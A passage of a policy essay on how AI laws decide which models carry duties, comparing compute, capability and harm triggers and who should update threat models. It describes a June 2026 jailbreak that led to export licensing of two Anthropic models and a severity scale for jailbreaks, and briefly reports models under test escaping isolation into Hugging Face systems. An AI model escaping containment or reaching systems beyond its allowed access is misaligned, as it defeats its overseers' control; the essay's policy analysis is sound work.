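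Covington found it unclear how the government would decide which models qualified. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that concern about effects motivated the order, but it used inputs as its trigger, with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The order lasted until 20 January 2025. A 2026 order has since created a category of "covered frontier models", for which government oversight is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

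| Text | What determines who has duties | What determines the subject of those duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Ability, compared with the most advanced models | Harm, with tiers based on ability |
| SB 53 | Computing power and revenue | Harm, with ability thresholds that developers choose |
| RAISE Act | Computing power and revenue | Harm, with ability thresholds that developers choose |
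| 2023 US order (revoked) | Ability at harmful tasks on paper, computing power in practice | Ability at tasks that pose a serious risk |

### Clear notice or lasting purpose

If a law applied to any model that solved 60% of a published set of software-exploitation tasks, a developer or regulator could test a model before release and find out whether the law covered it. But within a year or two, every leading model might reach 60%, and software companies might have fixed every flaw in the set. The law would also impose the same duties on a company that only used the model to check its own code as on one that sold it to any buyer.

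A law that covered any model "likely to contribute to a major cyberattack" would still serve its purpose as attacks changed. But developers would have to predict how others would use a model and how well the victims would defend themselves, and some would not learn that the law covered them until they lost in court.

A computing threshold gives developers the clearest notice of whether a law will cover them, because they know roughly how much computing power they will use before training starts. When California's Department of Technology reviews which developers the state's law should cover, it must consider whether developers can determine their status in advance, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

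Computing power is a proxy for general capability, which is itself only a proxy for harm. Gupta and Reddie note that Chinese companies trained two leading models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with US export limits. They also argue that small, specialised systems can be more useful as weapons than a much larger general-purpose model. A limit on computing power misses those systems and covers large models that nobody has a credible way to misuse.

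One proposal would define "AI weaponization" by its effects: physical, digital or psychological harm, an "asymmetric advantage" over an opponent, or substantial help towards either. A system would count if someone deliberately used it to produce one of these effects, or if it had the "objective immediate capability" to do so, whatever its developer intended. The definition covers models of any size but excludes a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to identify military targets.

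The phrase "objective immediate capability" again raises the problem of deciding which abilities count and how to measure them. Gupta and Reddie propose regularly updated tests, such as writing working exploits for vulnerable practice software, whose results would set the legal thresholds. Developers would have clear notice of the thresholds between updates, and the law's purpose would stay the same after each update. The definition is still broad, since by Gupta and Reddie's own account an asymmetric advantage can come from logistics software, which a developer may have written for supermarkets.

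### Lists and catch-all rules

US export law has long combined the two kinds of rule. The Commerce Control List describes goods by measurable properties. For example, it covers chemical reaction vessels that hold between 100 and 20,000 litres if the surfaces touching the chemicals are made of certain materials. An exporter can easily check the volume and the materials. But many of the vessels covered are used to make medicines, and a 95-litre vessel falls outside the entry no matter how dangerous the buyer is.

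End-use controls cover that gap by requiring a licence even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows that they will go towards making chemical or biological weapons. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability of that use, and officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate effort not to find out. The government can also settle doubtful cases in advance by telling a company that a particular sale needs a licence.

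An AI law could work the same way. Most developers could tell from published ability thresholds whether they had duties. A catch-all rule would require a developer to act if it learned, from its own tests or from the government, that a model below the thresholds offered a realistic path to severe harm. This would suit a company that runs its model for customers it can identify. It would work less well for open-weight models, because the developer has no way of knowing who uses them. A rule based on knowledge also gives developers a reason not to test their models, so the law would need to require testing as well. The EU Code does this, and the testing it requires includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

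Biosecurity rules combine lists with effects less reliably. US laboratories must register before holding any pathogen or toxin on the federal select agent list. The list gives clear notice, but it does not distinguish between storing a pathogen in a freezer and experimenting to make it spread more easily. Lists can also miss new threats. Gupta and Reddie cite work in which AI systems built for drug discovery generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of which were on no regulatory watchlist.

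In 2012, the US government began requiring extra review for research it funded if a project used one of 15 listed agents and could be expected to produce one of seven effects, such as making a vaccine less effective. These effects are harm-based categories, since different laboratory techniques can produce the same one. But a project had to meet both conditions, so a worrying experiment on an unlisted pathogen did not need the review. Under export law, by contrast, an item can require a licence either because it is on a list or because of its end use. A law on AI that applied only to models that were both above an ability threshold and within a known threat model would have the same gap as the 2012 policy.

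### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the US. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

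According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic understood that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It essentially involved asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws, as a company would when checking its own software. Anthropic replied that the flaws "all appear relatively simple" and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This is Anthropic's account, and the government may have had evidence that the company did not describe.

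The two sides could have agreed about everything the model did and still disagreed about the danger. The jailbreak revealed little new if the question was whether the model could find flaws in software, since Anthropic had been advertising that ability since April. If the question was how much an attacker gained, the answer depended on what other models could do with the same code, tools and time, and there was no agreed way to make that comparison.

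The government lifted the directive on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic's public statement about it. Researchers at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also had to meet conditions on detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity. The decision to restore access therefore relied on how hard the models were for outsiders to misuse, not on any finding that they were less capable than officials had feared.

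Two days later, Anthropic proposed a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It scores a jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how much capability it adds, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak scores 0 if a publicly available tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with equivalent supporting software and no extra expert help. If Anthropic was right about the other models, the June jailbreak would presumably have scored 0.

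The scale would have given both sides something specific to test, but like other measures of marginal risk, it has a rising baseline. A jailbreak's score would drop from 3 to 0 as soon as another company released a model that did the same thing for anyone who asked.

SB 53 partly solves this problem by excluding risks from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's answers by pointing out that a competitor's model gives similar ones. The exclusion covers only information, however, so it would not settle an argument about what a model can do with a codebase.

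### Who should have to assess the danger

Riegler and colleagues think the episode shows that regulators restricted a model because of a finding about a whole system: a model, a prompt and a task. Their own experiment is an extreme example of the difference between a model and a system, because a small model contributed almost nothing to a system that found nine flaws. They also cite a comparison in which one model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 tasks, depending on the scaffold.

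On one view, the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already applies this principle to product security. A manufacturer that builds someone else's component into its product must check the component and take responsibility for the security of the whole product, even if the component is free software.

The AI Act has no obvious role for a company that builds a scaffold around another company's model. Under guidance from the European Commission, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Building a scaffold requires no training. Other duties begin when a company puts a system on the market or into service, and a company that uses its scaffold only for testing may never do either.

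Riegler and colleagues propose a duty that would apply only to people who publish capability figures or rely on them, such as evaluators and buyers. They accept that attackers would ignore it, and they do not say who should pay when a system causes harm.

There are good reasons to keep the main duty on the model's developer. The developer can test a model before anyone else has it and delay the release if the results are bad. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also watch for misuse and cut off access. Regulators can identify the few companies that train the most advanced models much more easily than they can identify everyone who writes a scaffold. The scaffold also probably matters less for the strongest models, since Mythos Preview found serious flaws when given general programming tools and a short request.

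A developer can measure only what its own prompts and tools get out of a model, so its result is a lower bound, and someone with a better scaffold may get more. Riegler and colleagues concede that this is the best argument for restricting access to models. They also want developers to publish their results as lower bounds and describe the tools and prompts they used.

The EU Code already requires developers to test more than the model alone. Their tests must draw out at least as much capability as the relevant attackers could, and must use scaffolds equivalent to the ones customers are likely to use. These requirements cover foreseeable systems, but not a much better scaffold invented a year later.

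It makes sense to divide the duty to assess capability. The developer would assess the model with the best scaffolds it could reasonably obtain, and a company that built a stronger system around the model would assess what its additions made possible. Courts may need both assessments because SB 53 excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A court cannot apply that exclusion without knowing what the model and the other software each did.

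Sometimes one company has both roles. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models escaped and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus too much on the terms of a model's release and too little on how companies deploy and contain it. OpenAI controlled both the models and the test environment, so it would have had the duty on either view. But a law that applied only to public releases would not have covered the incident. Laws in California and New York cover internal use, and they require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months.

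### Who should update the threat models, and how often

Developers currently do most of the updating. The EU Code requires signatories to reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. For each model, they must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing it would no longer hold. California and New York require large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

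The states' own reviews are more limited. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether to change SB 53's definitions of the models and developers it covers. The department does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so the gap for cyberattacks with human involvement could remain even if people notice it. From 2028, New York's new AI office must also report every year, and it can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act.

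A yearly review is too infrequent for cyber capabilities, but a quarterly one would be reasonable. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9) but only about 1.6-fold in three months. Biological threat models also depend on things that usually change more slowly, such as laboratory equipment and the checks on DNA orders, so a yearly review may be enough if important events can trigger an earlier one. The US government has to review the select agent list only every two years, which would be much too slow for AI models.

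Developers should not write the threat models alone, because they lack governments' secret information about attackers and because every company benefits from a threat model that excludes its own product. Gupta and Reddie would have CAISI design the tests, keep it independent of the companies it assesses, and include outside researchers and civil society in overseeing it. Under their proposal, the Commerce Department would have to update its export thresholds when the tests showed that a dangerous task had become possible on cheaper hardware. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that a central tester could become a bottleneck and that companies could optimise their models for its benchmarks.

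A public body could instead maintain the shared parts of each threat model (the actors, their resources and the defences they face) and leave developers to apply them to particular models. The EU Code, for example, describes attackers trying to steal a model as a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Regulators could describe the people who might misuse a model just as precisely. Developers would then have to report any result that the shared threat model did not cover.

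Some events should prompt an immediate update, such as the failure of a defence that a threat model relied on, or the release of an open-weight model that can do a step that used to be the bottleneck. Developers would need time to adjust. The Code allows them six months when a model they have used as a safe point of comparison loses that status. For cyber, six months is longer than AISI's estimated doubling time, so developers would need temporary safeguards while they repeated their tests.
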